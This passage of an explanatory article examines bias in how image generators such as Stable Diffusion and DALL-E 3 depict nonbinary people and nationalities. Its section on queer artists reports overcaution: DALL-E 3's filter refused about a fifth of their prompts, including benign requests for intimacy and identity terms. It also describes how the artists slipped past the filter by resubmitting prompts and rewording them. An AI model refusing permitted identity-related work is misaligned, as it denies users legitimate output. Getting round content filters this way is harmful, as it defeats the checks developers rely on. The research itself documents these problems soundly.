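# How image generators depict nonbinary people and people of different nationalities

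## How a written prompt becomes a picture of a person

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture to match a written description, called a prompt. The best known are OpenAI's DALL-E and GPT Image models, Google's Imagen and Gemini image models (Google also calls the latter Nano Banana), and Stable Diffusion, an open-source model from the startup Stability AI. People use them for advertisements, slides, comics and much else. OpenAI's users alone create 4 billion images a week, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

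A prompt usually contains little detail about the person to be depicted. Someone who types "a photo of a person from Egypt" hasn't specified age, clothing, skin colour or surroundings, so the generator fills them in. Researchers have looked closely at how generators do this when the prompt specifies a nationality or a nonbinary person, meaning someone whose gender is not, or not only, man or woman. The pictures often rely on a few fixed markers, such as a hair colour, a hat or a desert. When the prompt is only "a person", many kinds of people rarely appear in the pictures.

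### From prompt to picture

The Egypt prompt is close to one that Ghosh and Caliskan gave to Stable Diffusion in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023). A commercial system would pass the Egypt prompt through a prompt reviser, a text encoder, an image model and a safety filter.

In the first step, prompt revision, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image is generated. It may lengthen, translate or otherwise change the prompt. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) notes that users typically cannot turn this step off. The web versions do not display the revised prompt, but programmers who use the model through its API, the interface for other software, can often read it. OpenAI's API reference page, *Images*, lists it as "revised_prompt". xAI withdrew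 this access, so Urman and colleagues could not include its system in their study.

In a hypothetical example, the seven words about Egypt might become a paragraph about a 40-year-old man in a linen shirt on a busy street at sunset. The user did not ask for these details, but the image model receives them all as part of the request.

In newer products, writing the prompt and drawing the picture are less clearly separate steps. A language model can talk with the user and call the image model as a tool, and OpenAI's *Image generation* guide explains how developers can set this up. The company's latest image models also have a "complexity" setting, which controls how much the model plans before it renders. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends trying the high setting when a prompt leaves design decisions open, and a prompt for "a person" specifies almost none.

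The text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text in a form the image model can use. In Stable Diffusion, the image model starts from random visual noise in a compressed form. A neural network repeatedly estimates which part of the noise to remove, guided by the embedding, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. The starting noise differs each time, so the same prompt gives a different picture on every run, and one picture is weak evidence about a generator. Ghosh and Caliskan made 50 pictures for each of their 136 prompts and used random starting noise, as an ordinary user would.

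The image model learned what to draw from captioned pictures on the web. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on material from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs in English and more than 100 other languages. What the model can draw for "Egypt" therefore depends heavily on which pictures people posted online with that word in the caption. Commercial developers publish less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists public internet material, data from partners, and contributions from users and the company's own trainers as sources, but does not describe the model's architecture. The noise-removal description fits Stable Diffusion and similar models but may not fit the newest commercial ones.

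The safety filter, which in practice is several filters, checks prompts and pictures for sexual, violent or otherwise unacceptable content. OpenAI checks the request before it reaches the image model, then the text and any pictures that go into the model, and then the finished image before the user sees it. Stable Diffusion's filter replaced each blocked picture with a black image. Filters also affect research because blocked pictures leave gaps in the sample. Urman and colleagues retried each refused prompt up to five times before recording it as blocked.

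How researchers access a model determines which of these stages their study tests. Ghosh and Caliskan ran Stable Diffusion from their own code, so no language model rewrote their prompts. A test of DALL-E 3 or GPT Image 1.5 covers both the language model that rewrites the prompt and the image model, and researchers cannot tell from the final picture alone which of the two supplied a given detail.

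### What "nonbinary" and "from Egypt" leave open

Gender here means a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. Gender expression is how someone presents through clothes, hair and manner. Perceived gender is the gender an onlooker infers. The three can differ in any combination. For example, a nonbinary person may have a beard and wear a suit, or have long hair and wear a dress, and strangers may regularly take them for a man or a woman.

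Viewers and software infer a generated figure's gender from its appearance, since the figure has no gender identity of its own. A study that counts "women" in a set of generated pictures is therefore counting the figures that a person or a classifier judged to be women. Researchers can't count nonbinary people this way, because no look distinguishes them, but they can ask nonbinary people what they think of the pictures. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024), in *I don’t see myself represented here at all*, interviewed 14 users of Stable Diffusion, three of them nonbinary, and relied on the gender and nationality that each person reported.

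Nationality is similarly complicated. Strictly, it is legal membership of a state, whereas ethnicity is shared descent, culture or language, and residence is where someone lives. A Nubian shopkeeper in Aswan is Egyptian by nationality and Nubian by ethnicity. A Sudanese engineer who has lived in Alexandria for twenty years is a resident of Egypt but not a national. "A person from Egypt" certainly covers the shopkeeper and arguably covers the engineer, and nothing else in the prompt clarifies which meaning is intended.

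Small changes in wording shift the meaning further. Ghosh and Caliskan wrote "a person from Asia" instead of "an Asian person" because the second phrase can confuse ethnicity with continental origin. A Californian whose great-grandparents came from Guangdong is Asian in ordinary American usage but is not from Asia. Few English speakers would call an ethnic Russian born in Kazakhstan Asian, although she is from Asia. The two phrases also appear in different captions on the web, so the model has learned them from different pictures.

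Countries and cultures also do not correspond one to one. Urman and colleagues use "contexts" instead of countries, partly to include Palestine and Taiwan without taking a position on sovereignty. They paired each context with a language, so Switzerland appears three times in their data and Finland twice. Their prompts describe everyday situations, such as a living room in Italy, in areas ranging from family life to policing. Their results therefore concern a country's scenery and objects as much as its people.

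### Five kinds of harm

Much of this research uses a list that Ghosh and colleagues take from earlier work by Dev and colleagues to classify the problems it describes. The list covers representational harm, which comes from how pictures depict a group, rather than allocational harm, which arises when people lose access to an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan. The wheelchair example below comes from a study by Mack and colleagues, and the other examples are invented.

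| Harm | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | The pictures overrepresent one belief about a group | Prompts for a disabled person produce people in wheelchairs |
| Disparagement | The pictures present a group as lesser than others | A farmer from one country is always ragged, a farmer from another never is |
| Dehumanization | The pictures present people as less than human | Faces come out monstrous for one group and ordinary for the rest |
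| Erasure | A group, or the variety within it, is missing | Fifty pictures of "a person from Australia" include no Aboriginal people |
| Unequal quality of service | The system works worse for some groups | A prompt in Arabic gives a garbled picture where the English version gives a clean one |

The categories overlap. If every picture of a group repeats one stereotype, the stereotyping also erases the members who do not fit it. Ghosh and colleagues do not regard the list as complete, and they do not treat every bias as a harm. In their view, a bias in the pictures is harmful when it carries an unjust stereotype.

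A related term is flattening, which means reducing a country or group to a narrow set of markers whatever the subject of the prompt. Urman and colleagues treat flattening as necessary for stereotyping but not sufficient. A generator that put the same grey office furniture into every Belgian scene, whatever the prompt described, would flatten Belgium without repeating any common belief about Belgians.

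### Measuring how alike two pictures are

To compare thousands of pictures, researchers turn each into a list of numbers called an embedding. They usually use CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP learned from captioned images to give a picture and its matching text similar embeddings, so researchers can compare pictures with words as well as with each other.

The standard comparison is cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists point in the same direction:

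cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose picture A has the embedding (3, 4), picture B has (4, 3) and picture C has (4, −3). Each embedding has length 5.

- A and B: (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
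- B and C: (4×4 + 3×(−3)) / (5×5) = 7/25 = 0.28
- A and C: (3×4 + 4×(−3)) / (5×5) = 0

By this measure, A and B are very similar, and A and C are not similar at all. Doubling A to (6, 8) would not change any of its scores, because they depend only on direction. The formula can give values as low as −1, but the studies of generated faces report scores between 0 and 1.

Ghosh and Caliskan compared each of the 50 pictures for one prompt with each of the 50 for another and averaged the 2,500 similarity scores. They also rated the pictures' similarity by eye, which helps in interpreting the scores. Pairs rated "very similar" mostly scored above 0.63, and "somewhat similar" pairs scored between 0.51 and 0.63. Scores from 0.41 to 0.51 corresponded to "neither similar nor dissimilar", scores from 0.28 to 0.41 to "somewhat dissimilar", and lower scores to "very dissimilar". The ratings and scores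 agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Other studies use the same calculation for different purposes. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan compared each picture with the other 49 made from the same prompt to find the most typical one. Urman and colleagues applied the calculation to revised prompts and subtracted the result from 1, so their higher scores mean bigger differences. They also used a different encoder, and scores from different encoders are not on the same scale.

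CLIP's embeddings both guide Stable Diffusion and score the pictures it produces, so the scores are not an independent check on the generator. Ghosh and Caliskan consider this overlap a reason to use the embeddings, while acknowledging that CLIP has known biases. If CLIP represents nonbinary people badly, the same fault will affect both the pictures and their scores. A cosine score also doesn't show whether two pictures are alike because of the faces, the lighting or the background. The method therefore needs people to check the pictures by eye.

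### The systems and their dates

The release dates below for the earliest models come from Itdaily's *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*, and those for GPT Image 1 and 1.5 come from Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, gives Google's own dates for the first three Nano Banana models. The later OpenAI dates come from the company's launch pages, including *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) and *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*.

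| Date | System | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | DALL-E (announced) | OpenAI |
| Mid-2022 | DALL-E 2 (public beta) | OpenAI |
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI |
| 2023 | DALL-E 3 | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | GPT Image 1 (for developers) | OpenAI |
| 2025 | Imagen 4 | Google |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) | Google |
| November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | Google |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI |
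| February 2026 | Nano Banana 2 | Google |
| April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and Sunburst | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst | OpenAI |

As of December 2026, OpenAI's current image models are GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst and the smaller, faster GPT-Image-2.6 Flare. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates both to 4 November. Google's newest is Nano Banana 2.1. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports, based on Google's announcement, that the model began rolling out to the Google Pics editor on 16 November. Some older models still run. In a December comparison, Meow Apps (2026), a maker of WordPress software, got pictures from nine OpenAI and Google models, including the original Nano Banana from August 2025.

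Published audits lag behind these releases, sometimes by years. In October and November 2023, crowdworkers ranked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 for Ghosh and colleagues. Urman and colleagues collected their DALL-E 3 data in January 2025, their Imagen 4 data in March 2026 and their GPT Image 1.5 data in April 2026. By the time their paper appeared in September, OpenAI had removed DALL-E 3 from its API on 12 May, according to its *Deprecations* page, and had released two further generations of its image models.

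## Four views of what a generator should draw

To call a set of generated pictures biased, researchers need some idea of what the generator should have drawn instead. Researchers disagree about this, as do developers and the people depicted. Four views cover most of the disagreement. The community view is that the people depicted should decide what counts as a good depiction of them. The realism view is that pictures should match the real population, or what users expect to see. The designed-variety view is that developers should vary the people shown whenever a prompt doesn't specify them. The no-single-picture view is that some identities have no correct look, so trying to depict them accurately is a mistake. Few people use these labels for themselves, and some researchers hold more than one of the views.

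### The people depicted as judges

The case for the community view starts with what people know about their own culture. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka judged pictures generated from prompts they had written. A Pakistani participant noticed that women pictured at the Press Club were wearing jewellery as if for a picnic, when women go there to protest. An Indian participant objected to a picture of people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. A generator can draw every object in such a picture correctly and still get the scene wrong, and an annotator from elsewhere would have no reason to notice.

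The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that one eye closed, and a thick description explains what it meant. Most automatic tests of generated pictures are thin in this sense, and can check things like whether Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the right shape. The participants also judged whether expected things were missing, whether details belonged to their own region, whether the parts of a scene fitted together, and what the picture implied. One Pakistani participant complained that every man had a beard, which repeated a Western stereotype even though no single bearded man was an error.

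A second argument is that letting the people depicted set the standard changes who controls the images as well as what they show. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. They use the cultural theorist Stuart Hall's term "regime of representation" for the system of images through which dominant media define a marginalised group. A generator trained on those images repeats them on a larger scale, and the group bears the consequences. Ghosh and colleagues propose a "harm-aware" design process that would involve the people depicted, and ethicists, in several rounds of testing before release, instead of leaving researchers to document the harm afterwards.

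In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) followed the disability activism slogan "nothing about us without us" and asked non-cisgender people, whose gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth, what they wanted from image generators. Their survey asked 35 people familiar with AI about seven policies. Most disliked the quick fixes, which included ignoring the identity word, ignoring every gender word, adding a flag or pin to an otherwise unrelated figure, and attaching a warning that the picture might offend. In four follow-up interviews, participants worried that warnings would make people associate the community with offensiveness. Training the model on more pictures of non-cisgender people was by far the most popular option. Respondents also asked for community involvement and for ways to customise the pictures. However, a minority found the warning fairly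 satisfactory, and some preferred that the generator keep following the prompt as it already did.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (November 2026), by researchers from Microsoft, Canva and two American universities, turns the community view into an automatic score. An organisation first collects 400 real photographs that show how its community wishes to appear, with a description of each. The researchers generate 300 pictures from a sample of those descriptions, and a community lead rates each picture from 1 to 5. A model trained on the ratings then scores new pictures. The researchers worked with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. The scores matched the communities' ratings significantly better than standard measures did, but the scorer was unreliable for one community that supplied fewer ratings.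 Nobody has yet shown that the method works for gender or nationality.

The difficulty is deciding who speaks for a community. The scoring method relies on one person, whose authority comes from first building a consensus among members. In the 2023 focus groups, participants from an oppressed caste described demeaning stereotypes of Dalits, the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, that other participants did not mention. Qadri and colleagues concede that dividing people into ever smaller communities does not solve this, because each one has its own hierarchy. Similarly, 30 of the 35 respondents to the survey by Ungless and colleagues were white and 34 lived in North America, Europe or Australia, so the survey provides little evidence of what nonbinary people in India want.

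Members of a community also disagree openly. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant asked whether the group wanted AI to "wash away our sins" by leaving out the electricity poles. Another thought ambassadors would want flattering pictures, while the group wanted the poles and the stray cats. A third argued that pictures of Pakistani women should show the culture rather than a small minority in Western clothes, and a fourth replied that one picture in four could show a modern woman. Qadri and colleagues hold that people work out what they want from a picture partly by arguing about it, so they do not treat the disagreement as a failure of the method.

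### Matching the population, or matching expectations

The participants who wanted stray cats and electricity poles were defending a form of realism. Researchers usually judge realism by statistics. Naik and Nushi, for example, compared DALL-E 2's pictures of occupations with American labour figures and treated the difference as the model's bias. This standard is attractive because anyone can check it. It also limits how far developers can impose their own ideas about society, and it keeps pictures from misleading people about who does a job or lives in a country.

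By the standard of population realism, a generator that draws only the most common type of person is inaccurate. A man from an Indian city told Ghosh and colleagues that he understood why rural people dominated the pictures of India, since most Indians live in rural areas, but he still expected one or two of the fifty pictures to look like him.

Under the other form of realism, an image should match what the user expects. A picture of a nurse that surprises the person who asked for it may not serve their purpose. The two forms of realism call for the same images only when users have accurate beliefs about the population.

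Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, tested what users want through an experiment with 719 people, a sample representative of the United States by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first answered 15 questions of the form "How many out of 10 firefighters are men?" Six covered the categories under study: CEO, firefighter, nurse, kindergartner, thief and terrorist. The other nine disguised the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people for one category, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and indicated which mix was appropriate.

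The researchers compared each answer with the same person's earlier estimate. In the table, "dominant gender" means the gender that is actually most common in the category, such as men among firefighters.

| Share of the dominant gender that the participant wanted | Idea of fairness it fits | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the share they believed was real | Match reality | 26% |
| Half | Equal numbers | 5% |
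| Less than half | Deliberately favour the underrepresented gender | 12% |
| All ten people, although they believed the real share was lower | Show a typical example | 14% |
| More than half, but none of the above | No exact match | about 36% |

The remaining 6% or so did not correctly identify a dominant gender, so the researchers left them out of this comparison. An exact match with reality was the most common single answer but far from a majority. Richter and colleagues consider 26% a lower bound, because participants had answered 15 questions and could easily have forgotten a number. Many of the inexact answers were off by only one person in ten. If those count as attempts to match reality, the share rises to roughly six in ten. In every category, the average answer was also well away from equal numbers and close to the participants' estimates. Men and women answered alike, as did people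 with more and less sexist attitudes.

These results support matching users' beliefs more than matching the statistics. On average, participants thought that 20% of CEOs were women and wanted women to make up about 34% of the CEOs shown. Women make up about 10% of Fortune 500 CEOs, a narrower group than CEOs in general. A generator that copied that figure would have shown fewer women than participants thought there were or wanted to see.

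The experiment did not allow for nonbinary people. It classified every figure in the pictures as a woman or a man, and the regression analysis included only the 701 participants who gave their own gender as male or female. The study also did not test nationality or ethnicity. The researchers add that a preference does not settle what is ethically right, though they think developers who depart from users' expectations should say so openly. They also say that generated pictures could shape later users' expectations, creating a feedback loop.

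### Variety by design

Developers have defended designed variety on different grounds at different times. In 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that gave no race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company said the pictures would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population", a realist argument that takes the whole world as its reference. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) relies much less on realism. The company had "consciously chosen" to show more diverse groups when the prompt didn't specify their make-up, and accepted that the result might not match the population of any particular culture or region.

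The best argument for this choice is that a generator has no neutral setting. Without intervention, DALL-E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, and could return very similar pictures each time it was given the same vague prompt. A developer that leaves this default in place is still deciding what hundreds of millions of pictures will look like.

Google has argued from the user's point of view. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that a person who asks for football players or someone walking a dog may want to see a range of people (Raghavan, 2024, quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). His post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained why Google had paused Gemini's pictures of people. Jack Krawczyk, a product director for Gemini, had already told Fox News Digital that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing", according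 to Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*.

Somebody must decide which traits to vary, however, and a set of images that is varied in one place can be uniform in another. A woman from Kashmir told Qadri and colleagues that a generator trying to include Muslims had merely reproduced her region's majority. For her, a varied set would include Muslim women without hijabs and women who were not Muslim. The same problem arises with gender. Cho, Zala and Bansal, whose study Richter and colleagues review, treat a share of 0.5 for each gender as unbiased. That standard leaves out nonbinary people, and adding a third category would not help a scorer who can judge only by appearance.

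OpenAI also acknowledged that rewriting a prompt to add variety can change its meaning, introduce new biases or go against what the user wanted. In early versions, the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none.

### No correct picture

The no-single-picture view rests on the difference between how people look and what their gender is. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues describe a related problem in auditing generators, which is that the usual definitions of diversity rely on the social categories of living people, but the figures in the pictures are synthetic. Even so, a generated face can suggest a standard for real people. The writer Roscoe, whom Ghosh and colleagues quote, fears that stereotyped pictures will teach young people that there is a "correct" way to look trans or nonbinary.

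Some of the main proponents of the community view accept part of this. Qadri and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no representation is "true", because every picture is made from some social position. One of their Pakistani participants wondered whether it was better "to just opt out", since there was so much existing media that AI pictures could never be representative.

Others see danger in accuracy itself. *Hyper-visible?*, an essay from the Schirn, an art museum in Frankfurt, points out that someone has to label faces and sort bodies into genders before an AI system can classify people in pictures. It argues that a system that recognises queer people more reliably could also help a hostile government find them, and that being hard to classify gives them some protection. The essay concludes that more diversity within existing systems is not enough, because classification is itself part of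 the problem.

The essay cites no case in which anyone used a generator's training data to identify queer people. Its established examples concern racism in facial recognition. Some of the people surveyed by Ungless and colleagues also feared a labelled collection of pictures of marginalised people, even though more training data was the most popular option. The researchers released their own labelled pictures only on request, partly because someone could use them to train a model to identify non-cisgender people.

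### Thirteen queer artists and DALL-E 3

Queer artists, meaning those outside heterosexual or cisgender norms, have an interest in these arguments both as people who appear in the pictures and as people who make them. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) worked with 13 queer artists in the United States, at least five of them transgender or nonbinary. The researchers gave them access to DALL-E 3 and the language model GPT-4 through a website that logged their prompts. They held ten one-hour workshops over five weeks, repeating each week's session once. The artists made 68 slides for the discussions, including letters to artists whose work helped train the models.

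One artist asked DALL-E 3 for "intimacy" 24 times. It refused five times and never drew a same-sex couple. He laid the results over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest and left gaps for the refusals. Two other artists made collages from the prompt "a queer person". The first collage showed thin, rich-looking people of about 22, nearly all with rainbow clothing or pins. The second, made by a lesbian artist, contained so few feminine people that she drew arrows to the two figures she recognised as lesbians.

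DALL-E 3 refused 401 of the group's 2,092 prompts, or 19%. It could refuse a prompt once and accept it the next time, so artists often resubmitted the same words. Others disguised their meaning. One asked for "two loaves of bread in the style of Tom of Finland", a cartoonist known for homoerotic drawings. Another found that DALL-E 3 rejected "cop" but accepted "police officer", and she gradually changed her prompt until she got a satirical picture of a police officer as a pig.

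Taylor and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to see which words predicted a refusal. "Female", "lgbtqia" and "multigender" were among the 40 words most associated with rejection, and "male" was among the 40 most associated with acceptance. The analysis included any word that appeared in at least three prompts, and it counted repeated prompts, so one artist who kept resubmitting a prompt could have pushed a word up the list. The researchers present the analysis as support for the artists' impressions, not as an audit of the filter.

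The artists' doubts about "better" models were mostly about style. Several found DALL-E 3 too polished, symmetrical and cheerful. One wanted something "haunting" and spent seven turns refining a prompt with GPT-4, without success. A Native American artist asked for pottery in the asymmetrical style of Juan Quezada and got repeated patterns, even after telling the generator that nothing should repeat. Another had liked earlier versions of DALL-E because their pictures came out "messed up and mushy". OpenAI had shut down the DALL-E 2 website, saying that DALL-E 3 gave higher-quality images. Taylor and colleagues reply that which images are better is a matter of taste, and that a company that keeps its models closed can take a tool away from people who prefer it. OpenAI has since retired DALL-E 3 too.

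Improving the product also leaves the company deciding what counts as good or safe. Taylor and colleagues would let users opt in to lighter moderation, support tools that communities control, and accept that some communities may not want to build generators at all. They also found a reason to object to designed variety. When an artist tried to criticise the police, DALL-E 3 drew mostly women of colour as the officers, and she felt that the images used their identities to make policing look legitimate.

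The group was small and, as far as the researchers knew, all of its members lived in cities. Most seemed more interested in testing or breaking the models than in using them for their art, though some found them useful for reference pictures, sketches for clients and cover letters. The group's complaints about symmetry may not apply to current generators, but the objection that one company decides what "better" means applies to any closed model.

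### "A nonbinary person from India"

This prompt specifies a gender and a country but leaves age, region, religion, class, clothing and body open. Ghosh and colleagues showed a nonbinary Indian interviewee pictures generated from a version of this prompt. The interviewee hoped that generators would one day show nonbinary people as "normal people".

A supporter of the community view would want many more such judges and would have to choose them carefully. A nonbinary student in Bengaluru and a hijra elder might not accept the same label, let alone the same picture. The hijra are a long-established South Asian community often described as a third gender. The closest test by Qadri and colleagues used a prompt for a painting of "Queer South Asia" with symbols of both. A Pakistani participant called the colours "gaudy" and compared the ill-defined dark bodies to early photography, which was designed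 around white skin. The researchers had chosen participants for their knowledge of a country, not for their gender, so even this panel was only partly suited to judge the picture.

Population realism helps only with the nationality in the prompt. A developer could match India's mix of ages, regions and religions, but there are no statistics on what its nonbinary people look like. Matching users' expectations is easier but riskier, because a generator that gives nonbinary people purple hair meets that standard if users expect it. In the experiment by Richter and colleagues, 14% of participants wanted ten people of the dominant gender, which suggests that some users prefer the typical case to an accurate mix.

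Under designed variety, four pictures might show a sixty-year-old farmer in Punjab, a young office worker in Chennai, a Christian teacher in Kerala and a shopkeeper in Assam, differing in build, skin tone and dress. The approach handles the open traits well, but it doesn't specify whether the pictures should signal that the person is nonbinary. If they don't, the user may see two men and two women and conclude that the word "nonbinary" had no effect.

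On the no-single-picture view, those four pictures would be fine, because any of the four people could be nonbinary. This view is close to a policy that the respondents to Ungless and colleagues firmly rejected, which was to ignore the identity word and draw the rest of the prompt. Whether the two differ in practice depends on what the generator draws once it drops the word. If it draws its default, it leaves out nonbinary people. If it draws a wide range of people, the word has still affected the results, although no single picture shows it.

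### Where the views part

People who hold these views need different evidence to judge what generators draw. A realist needs a population figure or a survey of users to compare the pictures with. A supporter of designed variety looks at how much the pictures in a set differ, and a supporter of the community view asks whether members recognise themselves. Someone who thinks that nonbinary people have no particular look would object to a count of "nonbinary-looking" figures, because it assumes such a look, as the generator does. Fifty nearly identical pictures would be a failure under almost all of these views, so evidence of sameness is harder to dismiss than a complaint about one picture.

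The source of a stereotype determines which proposals could work. If the web contains too few pictures of nonbinary people, the extra training data that respondents favoured might help. It would do much less if the purple hair is added by a language model rewriting the prompt, a step that developers have used to create variety. If the safety filter is removing pictures of some groups, neither better data nor better rewriting will bring them back.

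There are also two opposite accounts of who is harmed: people who never see themselves depicted, or see only a caricature, and people whom a system has learned to identify. A nonbinary person living under a hostile government could suffer both harms.

The disagreement over remedies is largely about who decides what to draw. Community scoring gives the decision to a representative, prompt rewriting gives it to the developer, and customisation gives it to the user. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a generator could ask the user a question before drawing people. The generator would then not have to guess what the user had in mind, but the people depicted would still have no say.

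## What generators draw when the prompt says only "a person"

The word "person" doesn't specify gender, nationality or skin colour, so the picture shows the generator's default. In the title of their 2023 paper, Ghosh and Caliskan described Stable Diffusion's default as a light-skinned, Western man. In tests, newer generators have also defaulted to light skin, but several mostly draw women. It is harder to tell whether the default leaves out nonbinary people, because researchers have relied on similarity scores and on gender labels that people or software gave to faces.

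### Stable Diffusion in 2023

Ghosh and Caliskan started from the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person". In three variants, they replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "person of nonbinary gender". They then added to each version one of six continents or one of 27 countries, mostly the five most populous on each continent. This made 136 prompts and 6,800 pictures in all. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, the newest open version at the time, and did not rerun any prompt.

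They did not sort the pictures by gender, to avoid misgendering faces based on visible features. They used CLIP embeddings to measure how closely the "person" pictures resembled each of the other sets. The average similarity was 0.64 for "man" (just inside "very similar"), 0.59 for "woman" ("somewhat similar") and 0.41 for "person of nonbinary gender" (on the border of "somewhat dissimilar"). These labels come from a scale they derived by rating pairs by eye.

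Place made a much bigger difference than the choice between "man" and "woman". The table gives the similarity between pictures of "a person" and pictures of "a person from" each continent, with the highest and lowest scores among the countries tested on that continent.

| Continent | Score | Highest country | Lowest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.71 | UK, 0.76 | Russia, 0.61 |
| North America | 0.68 | USA, 0.77 | Mexico, 0.47 |
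| Oceania | 0.64 | Australia, 0.74 | Papua New Guinea, 0.31 |
| Latin America | 0.49 | Brazil and Colombia, 0.46 | Peru and Venezuela, 0.42 |
| Asia | 0.43 | China and Japan, 0.47 | Indonesia and Bangladesh, 0.40 |
| Africa | 0.41 | Nigeria and Ghana, 0.39 | Ethiopia, 0.34 |

The figures above match the paper's results table and the announcement by the University of Washington (2023), where both researchers worked. The paper's abstract gives the reverse, 0.43 for Africa and 0.41 for Asia. This appears to be a mistake, but the two numbers are too close for it to affect any conclusion.

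The finding about skin colour rests on the researchers' own examination of the pictures as well as on the scores. The people in the "person" set were light-skinned, like those in the American and European sets, while the people in the African and Papua New Guinean sets were dark-skinned. Ghosh and Caliskan point out that light-skinned Western men make up less than a quarter of the world's population.

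The contrast was sharpest within Oceania. Pictures of "a person from Oceania" scored 0.77 against Australia and 0.74 against New Zealand, but only 0.31 against Papua New Guinea, which has the region's second largest population and is mostly Indigenous. Ghosh and Caliskan also write that Indigenous peoples are the majority in Oceania as a whole. This is wrong, because Australia has more than half of the region's population and few Australians are Indigenous. By the standard of population realism, most of the fifty pictures could reasonably show light-skinned people. But about ten should resemble people from Papua New Guinea, where more than a fifth of the region's people live, and the low score suggests that few or none did.

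In the university's announcement, Ghosh described the results as "a near-complete erasure of nonbinary and Indigenous identities". The Oceania pictures are good but imperfect evidence for the Indigenous half of that claim, since some Aboriginal Australians and Māori have light skin. The paper calls the similar absence of Indigenous people from the American pictures "less verifiable". For nonbinary people, the claim depends almost entirely on what the score of 0.41 means.

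### What the similarity scores can show

The gap of 0.05 between "man" and "woman" is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. Each average covers 2,500 pairs, but those pairs come from only 100 pictures, so a few unusual pictures could shift the average. The study also lacks a baseline score for identical prompts, which comparing two separate batches of "a person" would have provided.

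However, the gap recurred when the researchers added a continent or country to the prompts. "Person" was closer to "man" than to "woman" in 29 of 33 places. "Woman" was closer in Bangladesh, Mexico and Egypt, and the scores were equal in Papua New Guinea. This version of Stable Diffusion probably leaned towards men, but only slightly by this measure.

The scores for Papua New Guinea are strange. Pictures of "a person from Papua New Guinea" scored only 0.31 against pictures of "a man from Papua New Guinea", and the same against the woman and nonbinary versions. They were no closer to any of these than to pictures of "a person" with no country specified. If the figures are right, something other than nationality or gender, such as clothing or framing, must have separated the sets, but the table may contain an error.

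The drop from 0.59 to 0.41 for "person of nonbinary gender" is much larger, and the nonbinary version also came last in every other place tested. Its cause is less clear, since the score covers the whole picture and not only the face. If a generator gives nonbinary people brightly coloured hair, the score falls because the people in the "person" pictures don't have that hair. The score would also fall if the unusual phrasing produced blurrier or more stylised pictures.

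A generator that ignored the words "of nonbinary gender" would draw the same kind of people for both prompts and get a high score, as if its default included nonbinary people. A low score therefore shows that adding those words changes the picture a lot, not that nobody in the "person" pictures could be nonbinary.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) cites Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that CLIP tends to match the word "person" with white and male faces, and words for race or gender with other faces. Stable Diffusion processes prompts through CLIP, so this bias could help produce the default. It would not distort the scores as directly, because the comparison between two pictures does not use the word "person". But if CLIP learned more about some groups than others, it may measure resemblance less accurately for the groups it learned least about.

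Ghosh and Caliskan's defence is that Stable Diffusion itself relies on CLIP. This is a good answer to the objection that the fault lies in CLIP rather than Stable Diffusion, but a weaker one to the worry about measurement, since viewers don't see the pictures through CLIP.

The researchers also rated the pictures by eye, and their ratings agreed closely with the scores, which partly eases that worry. Viewers who are not researchers would probably see the same resemblances. But the researchers rated similarity rather than gender, so their ratings confirm that the "person" and "nonbinary" pictures looked different without showing whether gender was the reason.

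### Newer generators do not all default to men

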